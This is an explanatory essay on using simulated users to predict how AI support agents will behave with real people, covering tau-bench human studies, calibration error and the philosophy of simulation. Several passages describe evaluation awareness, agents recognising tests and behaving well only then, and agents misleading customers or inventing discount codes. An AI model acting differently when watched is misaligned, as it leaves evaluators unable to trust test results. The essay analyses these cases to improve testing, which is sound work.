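# Simulated users and imitated human behaviour as evidence about how AI systems will act

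## What is simulated, and what is it meant to predict?

Before developers release an AI system, they usually want to know how it will behave with the public, and much of their evidence comes from imitation. They let the system talk to simulated people, place it in invented situations, or give it the openings of old conversations and read its new replies. Some researchers also reason from the human writing that the system learned to imitate. In each case, the developer has to judge how well this evidence predicts the system's behaviour in real use.

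For example, an online shop that is about to open an automated support desk first tests its support agent in 2,000 conversations with simulated customers. The agent resolves 1,500 of them, or 75%, and the shop concludes that it will resolve the same share with real customers. If the conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way, and with 200,000 conversations it would be about a fifth of a point. But that margin covers only how much the figure would vary if the shop drew more customers from the same simulator, not how much it would differ with real customers.

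The shop needs external validity, meaning that a result from one setting also holds in the setting the shop cares about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. When the test is a simulation, researchers call this a sim-to-real gap, a term that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows from robotics.

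### What the shop is testing

Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text, now usually play both sides of such a conversation. Developers make an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the program learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of mostly human text, and when it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. In post-training, the developers train it further to behave like an assistant. Because the pretraining text contains the speech of all sorts of people, real and fictional, the model learns to portray many characters, which researchers call personas. The courteous assistant is one persona and the impatient customer without a receipt is another, so a single model can play either side of the shop's test.

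*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. The shop's agent looks up orders and issues refunds. The same glossary distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a content filter or a user interface. The shop will release a system made up of an LLM, written instructions, an order database and a refund tool. The test covers this whole system, and a prediction about the model alone may not hold for it.

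### Four kinds of evidence

The shop's 2,000 customers are simulated users. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, can simulate a user with a single prompt. The prompt gives an LLM a description of the task, an optional persona, what the user wants and the conversation so far, and the LLM writes the user's next line. A second version first uses a separate prompt to ask the LLM whether the user would continue the conversation. In this kind of test, the system's replies are real, but the evaluator simulates the customer, the errand and usually the database. If the shop also wants its simulated customers to match its actual clientele in their answers, their choices or the spread of both, it needs a simulated population, which is a much stricter requirement than making each customer believable.

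OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. The conversation before that reply is real, and the user had a real purpose, but the user's reaction to the new reply is missing because they never saw it. A shop with a year of chat logs could test its agent this way, but a shop opening its first support desk would have no conversations to replay.

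Simulated deliberation comes in two forms. In the first, LLMs play the people deliberating about a real question. To find out whether people would accept a stricter returns policy, the shop could have a dozen LLMs play customers, clerks and managers, let them argue, and count the votes. In the second, the system under test answers as itself, but about a case it is told is hypothetical. The shop could ask its support agent what it would do if a manager told it to hide a product recall, and would then be using the agent's stated intention in place of an observed action.

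Inference from human text does not require a staged interaction. The evaluator argues that people in the training text grow curt when customers insult them, so an agent trained on that text will too. Here the system under test does the imitating, and the text it imitates is real. Post-training complicates this inference because developers use it to move the model away from some of what the text contains. One theory, the persona selection model, holds that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the personas the model learned in pretraining.

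### Where the inference can fail

The shop's inference from 75% in the test to 75% at the support desk can go wrong in five places, starting with the mix of requests. Suppose half the simulated customers ask where a parcel is and half dispute a refund, and the agent resolves 90% of the parcel cases and 60% of the refund cases, for an average of 75%. If four in five real customers dispute refunds, the average falls to 66%, even with the same agent and perfectly realistic simulated customers. Release can also change the mix, because people bring new requests to a system once they learn what it can do. OpenAI lists this among the main possible sources of error in its own method.

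Zhou and colleagues, who ran tau-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, with human participants, describe simulated users as too cooperative, to the point of creating an "easy mode". In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that agents' success rates moved by up to 9 percentage points when a different LLM played the user. They also found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so the shop can't correct its 75% by subtracting a fixed amount.

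Tests can also differ from real use in their tools and surroundings, which is easy to overlook. A test database may respond immediately and contain no duplicate orders, while the real one may be slow and contain several. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns that testing a model only through direct access mischaracterises a model that developers will deploy as an agent. Replaying a real conversation does not remove the problem, because the web pages or files it depended on may have changed since.

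A model may also behave differently in a test if it recognises that someone is testing it. The ability or tendency to recognise this is called evaluation awareness, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This probably matters little for parcel enquiries, but it matters a good deal if the shop wants to know whether its agent would ever mislead a customer to close a case.

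The scoring method determines what counts as "resolved". Zhou and colleagues point out that simulated users often both play the customer and judge the service afterwards, and an LLM that is too agreeable as a customer may be too generous as a judge. Tau-bench avoids this by checking whether the database ends up in the expected state. But this check gives the same score to a completed refund and a correctly explained refusal, and it doesn't capture whether a customer needed nine messages to get the refund and will never come back.

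In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that errors from the test environment and errors from the mix of conversations can run in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the support desk opens and the agent does resolve 75%, the simulated customers may still have been too easy and the mix of requests too hard. With the next version of the agent, those errors might no longer offset each other.

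People may claim that a simulation's conversations look real, that it gives the right average, or that it predicts what will change when the developer alters the system or the situation changes. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Developers usually need the third to be true.

### Three predictions of rising difficulty

How much a given error matters depends on what the shop wants to predict. The least demanding prediction is which of two systems is better. Suppose a rival product resolves 68% in the same test. If the simulated customers make the test easier by the same amount for both products, the shop's agent is still the better one. The comparison misleads only if the simulation favours one product, for instance because one agent has a habit that simulated customers tolerate and real ones don't.

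Predicting how often something happens is harder than predicting which of two products will do better, because an error shared by both products cancels out only in the comparison. A shop with 10,000 enquiries a month would have to pass 2,500 of them to human staff at a success rate of 75%, and 3,400 at 66%. If it hires enough staff for 2,500 and gets 3,400, it will be short-staffed even if it picked the better product.

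The hardest thing to predict is which new failures will appear. Suppose the agent occasionally invents a discount code. Nobody at the shop has thought of this, so no score measures it, and the conversations in which it happens may even count as successes. To find it, someone has to read the transcripts without knowing what to look for. The failure also has to occur in the test. If it happens once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 2,000 has about an 82% chance of missing it entirely, but once the support desk is open, it will happen roughly once a month.

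Williams and colleagues check their own forecasts in three ways. They ask whether the simulation correctly predicted that a known misbehaviour would become more or less common, how close the predicted rate was to the real one, and whether their list missed any important misbehaviour. They call matching the rates the most ambitious of these measures, because accurate rates would also give the direction of change. Finding new failures is arguably more important, though, because an evaluator can only forecast the rate of a failure that someone has already named and learned to detect.

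### From hand-written callers to LLMs

Simulated users are much older than LLMs. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann et al., 2006) traces them through the telephone booking systems of the 1990s. Some very early simulators followed fixed rules and so lacked the variety of real callers. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical simulator, which learned from recorded calls how often people give each kind of reply to each kind of question. It took account only of the system's last question, so a simulated caller could say she was flying from New York and then give New York as her destination. Later designs gave the caller a goal and a rough memory.

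*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes the agenda-based design that followed, in which the simulated user keeps a stack of things still to say or ask and revises it after every turn. An engineer can read the agenda to see why the simulated user acted as it did. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that the neural simulators that came next were much less transparent and needed a lot of training data.

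Researchers built many of these simulated callers to train booking systems by trial and error, which required more calls than they had recorded. The survey mentions systems with some 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states, while collections of annotated calls held about a thousand each. Simulated callers could supply any number of calls. Researchers then usually tested the finished system on the same simulator that had trained it.

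In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted three simulators to the same 697 recorded dialogues and had a flight-booking system learn a strategy from each. A dialogue earned points for every detail the system obtained and confirmed, and lost one point for each system action. The strategy learned from the crudest simulator scored 129.9 when tested on that simulator, against 108.2 for the best hand-designed system in the recordings. It scored only 62.9 on a more sophisticated simulator. If the second score is closer to how the strategy would do with real callers, developers who relied on the first would have picked the wrong system. The retest involved no live callers, so it shows that the simulators disagreed but leaves open how people would have responded.

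The survey's further analysis suggests that the learned strategies would have trouble with people too. All of them, including those from the better simulators, asked for every missing detail at once. In the survey's example, the system asks for the origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat in a single turn. None of the simulators had a good model of cooperativeness, so the simulated callers answered everything. The simulators were built from recordings of people using older systems, which contained little evidence of how people react to so many questions at once. A simulator that fits past behaviour well can still fail as soon as the system under test does something new.

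LLMs removed much of the labour of building simulated users. A developer can now describe a customer in a paragraph instead of writing rules or collecting calls, and the simulated customer can talk about nearly anything. Demand for simulated users grew at the same time. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) explains that researchers traditionally evaluate a conversational agent by comparing its replies with stored ones, which does not let them watch it work through a live exchange. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, write that simulated users produce large amounts of data quickly, reduce the need for sensitive records of real people, and cost less than A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on live users. The shop can also let its agent make mistakes without any real customer losing a refund.

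The shop can also repeat the test, sending the same 2,000 simulated customers to next month's agent and comparing the results. However, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns that a simulated user may behave differently when a newer version of the LLM plays it. If the supplier has replaced the LLM that plays the customers between the two tests, a rise from 75% to 80% may come from easier customers, and the shop would have to run the old agent again to find out.

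## When does a simulation count as evidence about the real thing?

The shop is trying to learn how its agent will do with real customers by testing it with a computer program that plays them. Philosophers of science have disagreed for more than two decades about whether researchers can learn about the world from simulations as they can from experiments. In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) distinguishes the object, which a researcher studies, from the target, which she wants to know about. In a drug trial on mice, the mice are the object and human patients are the target. For the shop, the object is 2,000 conversations with simulated customers, and the target is the conversations real customers will have once the support desk opens.

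### Shared matter

Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan, who write on the philosophy of economics, think experiments have an advantage over models because what is studied is made of the same kind of stuff as what it stands for. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, describes an experiment as a version of the real world inside an artificial laboratory, and a model as an artificial world built to represent the real one. An economist who has students trade in a classroom is studying people to learn about people, so many of the causes that make people trade as they do will be present, including some the economist has never thought of, whereas a computer model contains only what its builder put in. Guala draws a similar line between a "deep, material" correspondence and a merely "abstract, formal" one, and Parke calls their common position the materiality thesis.

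Wendy Parker, a different philosopher from Parke, had already replied that shared matter does not guarantee a better inference. The object studied has to resemble the target in the ways that are relevant to the question, and those may not include what it is made of. For example, a forecaster learns more about tomorrow's weather from a computer model than from a tank of air.

Parke strengthens the reply with an experiment that has been used to draw inferences about two different targets. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold, and researchers inferred that the same mechanism might be at work in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory. That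 inference depends on the kinship between the bacteria, which fits the materiality thesis. In one population, Lenski's group also saw average cell size stay level for 300 generations, grow by over 25% in the next 100, and level off again. They suggested that a similar process might explain sudden bursts of change in the fossil record. What the fossil creatures were made of hardly matters for this inference, so long as they lived in constant surroundings and useful mutations were rare.

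Parke concludes that we cannot judge the strength of an inference just by whether it comes from an experiment or a simulation. She grants that a physical sample is often the best place to start when researchers know little about the target, so it makes sense to test new drug combinations on mice and volunteers rather than on a simulated body. When researchers know a great deal, as with the bond angles in familiar molecules, a calculation can be just as good as laboratory work. By this standard, a shop opening its first support desk would often do best to start with real customers rather than simulated ones, because it knows little about how its customers will behave.

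Roush (2018) still argues that, on certain questions, a simulation is always one step behind the corresponding experiment if everything else is equal. She also argues that other philosophers have mistaken the source of the experiment's advantage, a property of natural kinds, for material similarity. But she adds that everything else is rarely equal, because of cost and morality. If the shop can afford either 50 recruited people or 2,000 simulated ones, choosing the recruited people raises the margin of error from about two percentage points to about 12. The recruited people would also be complaining about parcels they never ordered, so the shop would still have to justify an inference from their behaviour to that of real customers.

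### Surprise and confounding

Morgan's second argument concerns unexpected findings. An economist who builds a model knows what went into it, so if the results surprise her, she can trace them back to the model and explain them in its terms. But people in an experiment can do something that no existing theory explains, which can confound the whole profession.

Parke objects that surprise and confounding describe the researcher's state of mind, and proposes looking at what causes the surprise. Sometimes the cause is that the object behaves unexpectedly during the study, which happens often in simulations. In Avida, a program in which "digital organisms" copy themselves and compete for computing resources, researchers wanted a population that could not adapt. They ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed the mutants with beneficial mutations. The population kept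 adapting anyway, because the organisms had evolved a way to detect the test environment's inputs and performed worse there, so they were not killed.

In other cases the surprise comes from a hidden mechanism in the object. Barbara McClintock discovered in maize that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, when biologists believed their positions were fixed. Parke thinks simulations can also contain hidden mechanisms of a sort, since very simple rules for individual agents can unexpectedly produce migration or unequal wealth across a population. But she concedes that material systems arguably put researchers in a much better position to find hidden mechanisms at the level of the molecule or the individual.

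This concession matters for the shop, because what it doesn't know is mostly about individuals. Some real customers may be writing on behalf of an elderly parent whose name is on the order. If the LLM never plays such a customer, the shop won't discover the problem even in 200,000 conversations. Morgan's reason for the limit applies less neatly to an LLM, because nobody chose its contents the way an economist chooses her equations. A simulated customer can do things that baffle everyone at the shop, but the explanation may lie in the LLM and its training, in which case the shop has learned nothing about its customers.

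### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, distinguish two ways in which a study can yield knowledge of the world. In discovery, the researcher observes or experiments on the world itself. In inference, she works out what follows from what she already knows. A computer simulation involves no new observation of its target or experiment on it, so they classify it as inference, a very long argument from the assumptions its builders put in.

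Their hardest case is the Monte Carlo simulation, which seems to make discoveries because it uses random numbers. To estimate π/4, a computer draws random numbers *r* between 0 and 1, calculates √(1 − *r*²) for each, and averages the results. In one series, the average was 0.816 with 100 numbers, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000, which matches the true value to three decimal places. The numbers can come from coin tosses, a Geiger counter or software with no real difference to the result, so the computer is not discovering anything about coins. More numbers only bring the average closer to what the formula already implied. In the same way, more simulated conversations bring the shop's 75% closer to whatever figure its simulator implies.

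One objection is that people can follow arguments but not the steps of a large simulation. Beisbart and Norton reply that an argument need not be comprehensible to humans. Thomas Hales's proof about the densest packing of spheres is still a proof, even though it required a computer to solve about 100,000 separate problems and twelve referees, after four years of work, could not affirm that all of it was correct.

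The reply works, but the researcher still has to justify how they interpret the output. On their account, a simulation consists of a computation and a further argument that the output means what the researcher takes it to mean. For π/4, a theorem supplies that argument. For a simulated customer, the premises of the computation are the prompt and the LLM's billions of numerical settings, which nobody can read as claims about shoppers, and no theorem connects the output to real shoppers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a broad definition of simulation that includes the procedures researchers use to justify their inferences. By that definition, a shop that has 2,000 transcripts but no comparison with people has done only part of a simulation study.

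Beisbart and Norton also allow a possible exception that is close to the shop's case. They would not object to calling the use of a physical device a real experiment if it gave the right sort of random numbers but nobody knew their distribution, so that no software could imitate them. Nobody knows in advance the distribution of replies from an LLM's simulated customers either, and people have to run the LLM to find out. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM is itself software, and because the shop doesn't know whether it gives the right sort of replies.

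Beisbart (2017) argues in *Are computer simulations experiments?* that simulations can model possible experiments, and often do, without being experiments themselves. An experimenter intervenes on a system and observes that same system to learn how it reacts. Someone running a simulation changes the starting conditions and watches the output, which stand in for intervening and observing. Beisbart uses this parallel to explain why simulations feel like experiments. Parker had argued that a simulation is literally an experiment on the computer. Beisbart answers that researchers usually observe nothing about the hardware and may not even know which machine in a network ran the simulation.

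Beisbart's most useful argument concerns what he calls over-control. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tested whether the Earth moves through an ether, the medium then thought to carry light. Their apparatus rested on many assumptions, but those assumptions did not settle the result. A simulation replacing the experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, an answer to whether the Earth moves relative to the ether, and that assumption would determine the result. Beisbart considers the objection that researchers often can't foresee what a simulation will show, and replies that they trust the output only because they trust the assumptions and believe the output follows from them. So a simulation cannot by itself refute the assumptions it runs on. If the shop's LLM portrays people as patient, no number of simulated complaints will show that people are impatient.

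### Evidence that other evidence exists

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, argues that a result can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists, even if it only works out the consequences of what someone put into the simulation. For example, a patient whose reliable pathologist tells him that his tumour is benign has good reason to think that the medical evidence points that way, even though he has not examined the cells himself.

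Parker's main example is Sam, a meteorologist who sees a computer forecast of 41 °C for his city in two days. The forecast rests on recent atmospheric observations that Sam may never have seen and on specialist physics that he only partly knows. He therefore learns something new, although the simulation only derived what its inputs implied. An astrophysicist who already knows the equations, and simulates them to see what they imply, learns only the consequences of what she knew. Parker's view is thus compatible with treating simulations as arguments, and it explains why someone can still learn something new from the conclusion of such an argument.

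For the shop, the other evidence would be the human writing from which the LLM learned. If a simulated customer gives up when the agent asks for the order number a third time, that may indicate that many people in the training text gave up in similar circumstances, and the shop's staff haven't read all that text. But Sam relies on the forecast because he has checked that it was almost always within a few degrees in recent summers. Without a similar record for the simulation, the shop knows that the LLM learned from a great deal of human writing, but not whether it accurately predicts what customers will do.

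Parker also treats reliability as specific to a domain of application. A system may reliably predict tomorrow's maximum temperature at Heathrow but be much less reliable for all major European airports over five years. Scientists often lack the data to test a simulation where they most want to use it, for example because conditions there are unprecedented. The old booking simulators had this problem when the systems trained with them began to ask for six details at once.

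### The extrapolator's circle

To trust its simulated customers, the shop needs to know that they resemble real ones in the relevant respects. But checking this apparently requires finding out how real customers behave with the agent, which would make the simulation unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. It arises for any model, including a mouse used in place of a human patient.

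Steel's solution is to compare model and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that affects the outcome. A toxicologist can find out whether people break down a chemical as mice do without poisoning anyone. The shop could likewise divide a support conversation into stages: the customer describes the problem, finds the order number, reads the agent's answer, and accepts it or doesn't. The shop could learn from old e-mails how clearly people describe their problems and how often they leave out the order number, without knowing the success rate it is trying to predict. This approach fails if the important difference lies at a stage that nobody thought to compare.

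Sam avoids this circularity by relying on a track record. He compares past forecasts with past weather, then trusts the next forecast before anyone can check it. After opening, the shop could likewise check its simulated customers against a few months of real conversations, then use the simulated customers to test the next version of the agent. This assumes that the simulator, though checked only against the old version, will still predict fairly well how customers react to the new one. The assumption is reasonable if only the greeting has changed, but risky if the new version can refuse refunds for the first time.

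Strong theory can also break the circle, as it does for the chemist calculating bond angles, but there is no comparably exact theory of how annoyed customers behave. A more modest option is to make the conclusion conditional. Lenski's group said only that the process they saw in their bacteria might explain the fossil record to the extent that certain conditions held in nature. Similarly, the shop could say that its agent resolves 90% of parcel enquiries if customers supply an order number, and then find out separately how many do. This is weaker than a forecast for the support desk, but staff can defend it.

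All these ways out of the circle use some knowledge of the target. The circle would be inescapable only if the shop had to know everything about its customers before it could learn anything from the simulation. In practice, the shop has to work out how much real evidence to collect, and from which kinds of conversation.

### A test that is half experiment

Most of this debate concerns simulations in which the computer imitates the whole target. The shop imitates only the customers and their surroundings, and tests the same agent that it plans to release. Parke says that an object of study corresponds most closely to its target when the two are identical, and that scientists rarely achieve this. Evaluators of AI systems routinely achieve it for the agent's side of the conversation.

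The shop's test of the agent also meets Beisbart's conditions for an experiment, since the staff send the agent messages and observe how it reacts to learn about it. This holds even if the agent's replies follow from its settings, as a simulation's output does. The shop wants to learn about the program itself, and the staff don't need to assume anything about its replies to run the test. Beisbart similarly argues that watching a fluid is an experiment even if the physicist knows the equations that govern it but can't solve them, because she could watch it without knowing them.

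The same 2,000 transcripts therefore support different claims to different degrees. If the agent invents a discount code in one of them, the shop has seen that its agent can do this, even though the customer was simulated. If the shop wants to know how often the agent will do it at the support desk, simulated customers have to create the circumstances that lead to it about as often as real customers do. And if the transcripts suggest that people accept a refusal once the agent explains it, the only evidence is the behaviour of simulated people. Even the agent's real replies become less representative as a conversation goes on, because each one responds to a history that the simulator partly generated. By the ninth message, a small difference in how the customer began may have led to a conversation that real customers would seldom have.

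Another problem arises when the agent and the simulated customer are both LLMs that learned from similar text. Suppose a shop's agent misstates the returns policy in 10% of conversations. If real customers overlook the mistake one time in five, they will object in 8% of conversations. A simulated customer may have learned the same wrong idea about returns and overlook the mistake four times in five. The shop will then see an objection in only 2% of conversations, and the other 8% may look like successes. These rates are invented, but they show how correlated errors can hide a fault that unrelated errors would expose. The materiality thesis recommends that the object be similar to the target, but here the similarity is between the agent and the simulated customer, and it makes the test worse.

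### What a pass is worth

Parker calls a fact a good indication of a hypothesis if the fact is likely when the hypothesis is true and unlikely when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a new result should multiply the odds of the hypothesis. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent is safe, meaning that it will not mislead customers in order to close their cases. A safe agent passes the test 95% of the time, because even a safe agent sometimes fails a badly designed case. An unsafe agent passes 20% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. If the staff thought beforehand that the agent was 80% likely to be safe, their odds were 4 to 1. A pass raises those odds to 19 to 1, which is a 95% probability of safety.

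Now suppose that an unsafe agent can recognise the test, much as the Avida organisms did, and always behaves well when it does. If it recognises seven tests in eight and passes 20% of the rest, it passes 90% overall. The factor falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, even though the transcripts may look as good as before.

| Tests that an unsafe agent recognises | How often it passes | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of safety | Probability of safety after a pass, starting from 80% |
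|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.75 | 95% |
| Half | 60% | 1.58 | 86% |
| Seven in eight | 90% | 1.06 | 81% |

A failure remains informative for longer. In the last row, a safe agent fails 5% of the time and an unsafe one 10%, so a failure still halves the odds that the agent is safe, which lowers the probability from 80% to about 67%.

Repeating the test helps much less when the staff don't know how often an unsafe agent would recognise it. If unsafe agents never recognised tests, ten passes in ten independent tests would multiply the odds of safety by 4.75 ten times over, or by nearly six million. If the staff instead think an unsafe agent is equally likely to recognise no tests or seven in eight, ten passes multiply the odds by only about 3.4, because nearly all the unsafe agents that pass ten tests are the kind that recognises most tests.

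The shop would probably gain more by lowering the unsafe agent's pass rate than by raising the safe agent's. Fixing the badly designed cases so that a safe agent always passes raises the factor only from 4.75 to 5, while halving the unsafe agent's pass rate from 20% to 10% doubles it to 9.5. The unsafe agent's pass rate is harder to measure, though, because the staff need an agent they already know to be unsafe. They could build one on purpose, but they would only be measuring how well the test catches the faults they knew how to build.

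## Do agents that succeed with simulated users succeed with people?

The shop could check its simulated customers by giving people the same errands and letting them talk to the same agent. Two research groups made this comparison in 2026 with tau-bench. In both studies the agent did worse with people than with most simulated users, though not on every kind of task.

### How tau-bench works

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an LLM plays the customers of an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. The shop has a written policy, a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and tools the agent can use to look things up or change the database. There are 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

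In one task, the LLM is told to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and her messages are very brief. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. It has the policy and the tools, and she can't see what it looks up. They take turns until the LLM playing her signals that she has finished.

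A program then compares the database with the single correct final state, in which the shop has accepted the water bottle and nothing else has changed. It also checks that the agent's messages contained the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

This scoring works only if each instruction leads to exactly one correct outcome. The researchers therefore ran each task with LLMs as both user and agent, and rewrote the instruction until they saw no more ambiguity. They still blamed the instruction, rather than the agent, for 4 of the 40 failed conversations they read. An agent can also score 1 despite making a mistake, for example if it returns the bottle without asking Mei for the confirmation that the policy requires.

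Yao and colleagues also repeated the tasks. GPT-4o, the best agent they tested, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The attempts differed only in the random wording of the two LLMs. If small variations in wording change the outcome this often, a person who talks quite differently from an LLM might change it even more often.

### The same tasks with 451 people

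Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people attempted each task, and 31 LLMs then played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose LLMs, and reached 77.8% with one of them.

The researchers compared simulated and human customers on four dimensions of behaviour.

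| Dimension | What the researchers counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, against 15.3% of people's |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | UserLM-8B, an LLM trained to play users, gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per turn, and people 2.6 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions | GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns, and people in 7.3% |
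| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusation, changes of plan | GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of turns, and people in 8.4% |

The transcripts show how these habits help the agent. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person answered in fragments and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered the details and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a reservation for the wrong trip. The person said so and later just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o left the agent to notice the mistake, then apologised and told it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The counts for the fourth dimension are cruder than these examples because they include emotional or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, not only after the agent made a mistake.

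To score each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues double the smaller of the simulated and human figures, divide by their sum and multiply by 100. For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48, and a perfect match would give 100. Averaging the scores within each dimension gives D1 to D4. The User-Sim Index combines these with two further measures:

User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

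ECE (expected calibration error) measures how far the agent's success with simulated users departs from its success with people. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the service match human ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

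An overall score of this kind combines how closely a simulator behaves like people with how well it estimates an agent's success rate, and a shop needs to know these separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved rather unlike people and scored only 61.9, yet its calibration error was 0.086, nearly as low as the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, but its calibration error was twice as large, at 0.172. So a simulator can sound more human and still give a worse estimate of how often the agent succeeds. Simulators can also underestimate the agent's success. The agent did worse with the four LLMs that developers had trained specifically to play users or sound human than it did with people, and the researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to their realism.

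LLMs simulating customers also gave the agent higher ratings than people did in a short survey after each conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people only on whether the agent had completed the task.

The database check was little better as a guide to what participants thought. They considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored 0, and failed or only partly done in 33% of those it scored 1. In some of the latter, the agent may have correctly refused a request, which also scores 1. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for both scores. A shop would therefore learn little about customer satisfaction from this score, even with human participants.

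### Too easy on average, too hard on the hardest tasks

Seshadri and colleagues used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first varied the LLM that played the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two suppliers could therefore report success rates nearly nine percentage points apart for the same agent if they tested it with different simulated customers.

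To compare simulated users with people, the researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They chose three tasks at each of the six success levels, from zero to five successful runs, which gave 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each.

Both groups of researchers measure calibration error by difficulty. They sort the tasks into bins, take the gap between simulated and human success in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps:

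ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |s<sub>b</sub> − h<sub>b</sub>|

Here s<sub>b</sub> and h<sub>b</sub> are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people in bin b, and n<sub>b</sub> / N is that bin's share of all N cases. To compute these shares, Zhou and colleagues count tasks, while Seshadri and colleagues count conversations with people.

Suppose our shop compares simulated and human customers on 100 errands, with these invented results:

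| Errands | Number | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 96% | 90% | +6 |
| Moderate | 30 | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| Hard | 20 | 10% | 30% | −20 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 13 percentage points. But the agent's average success is 71% with simulated customers and 66% with people, a difference of only five points, because the simulation overestimates success on easy and moderate errands and underestimates it on hard ones, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose the real support desk gets 20 easy errands, 20 moderate ones and 60 hard ones in every 100. With the same success rates on each kind, the simulation predicts an average success of about 39%, but the average with people is 46%, so the simulation now underestimates the agent's average success instead of overestimating it.

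Seshadri and colleagues found this pattern with their American participants. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, just under five points below its average with simulated users, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

People probably do better on the hardest tasks partly because they vary more. If the LLM playing the customer always words a request in a way that confuses the agent, the agent will fail every run, whereas some people will happen to word it differently. The way the researchers sorted the tasks may also explain part of the gap. They put a task in the hardest bin if the agent failed it five times out of five, and used those same runs to calculate the simulated success rate of 0%. An agent with a 30.8% chance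 of success would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so the agent may just have been unlucky on some of these tasks. Luck is a less likely explanation for the tasks at 60%. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks, so if chance had misplaced some of them, its success rate should have risen slightly on a second try, but it fell to 39.0%.

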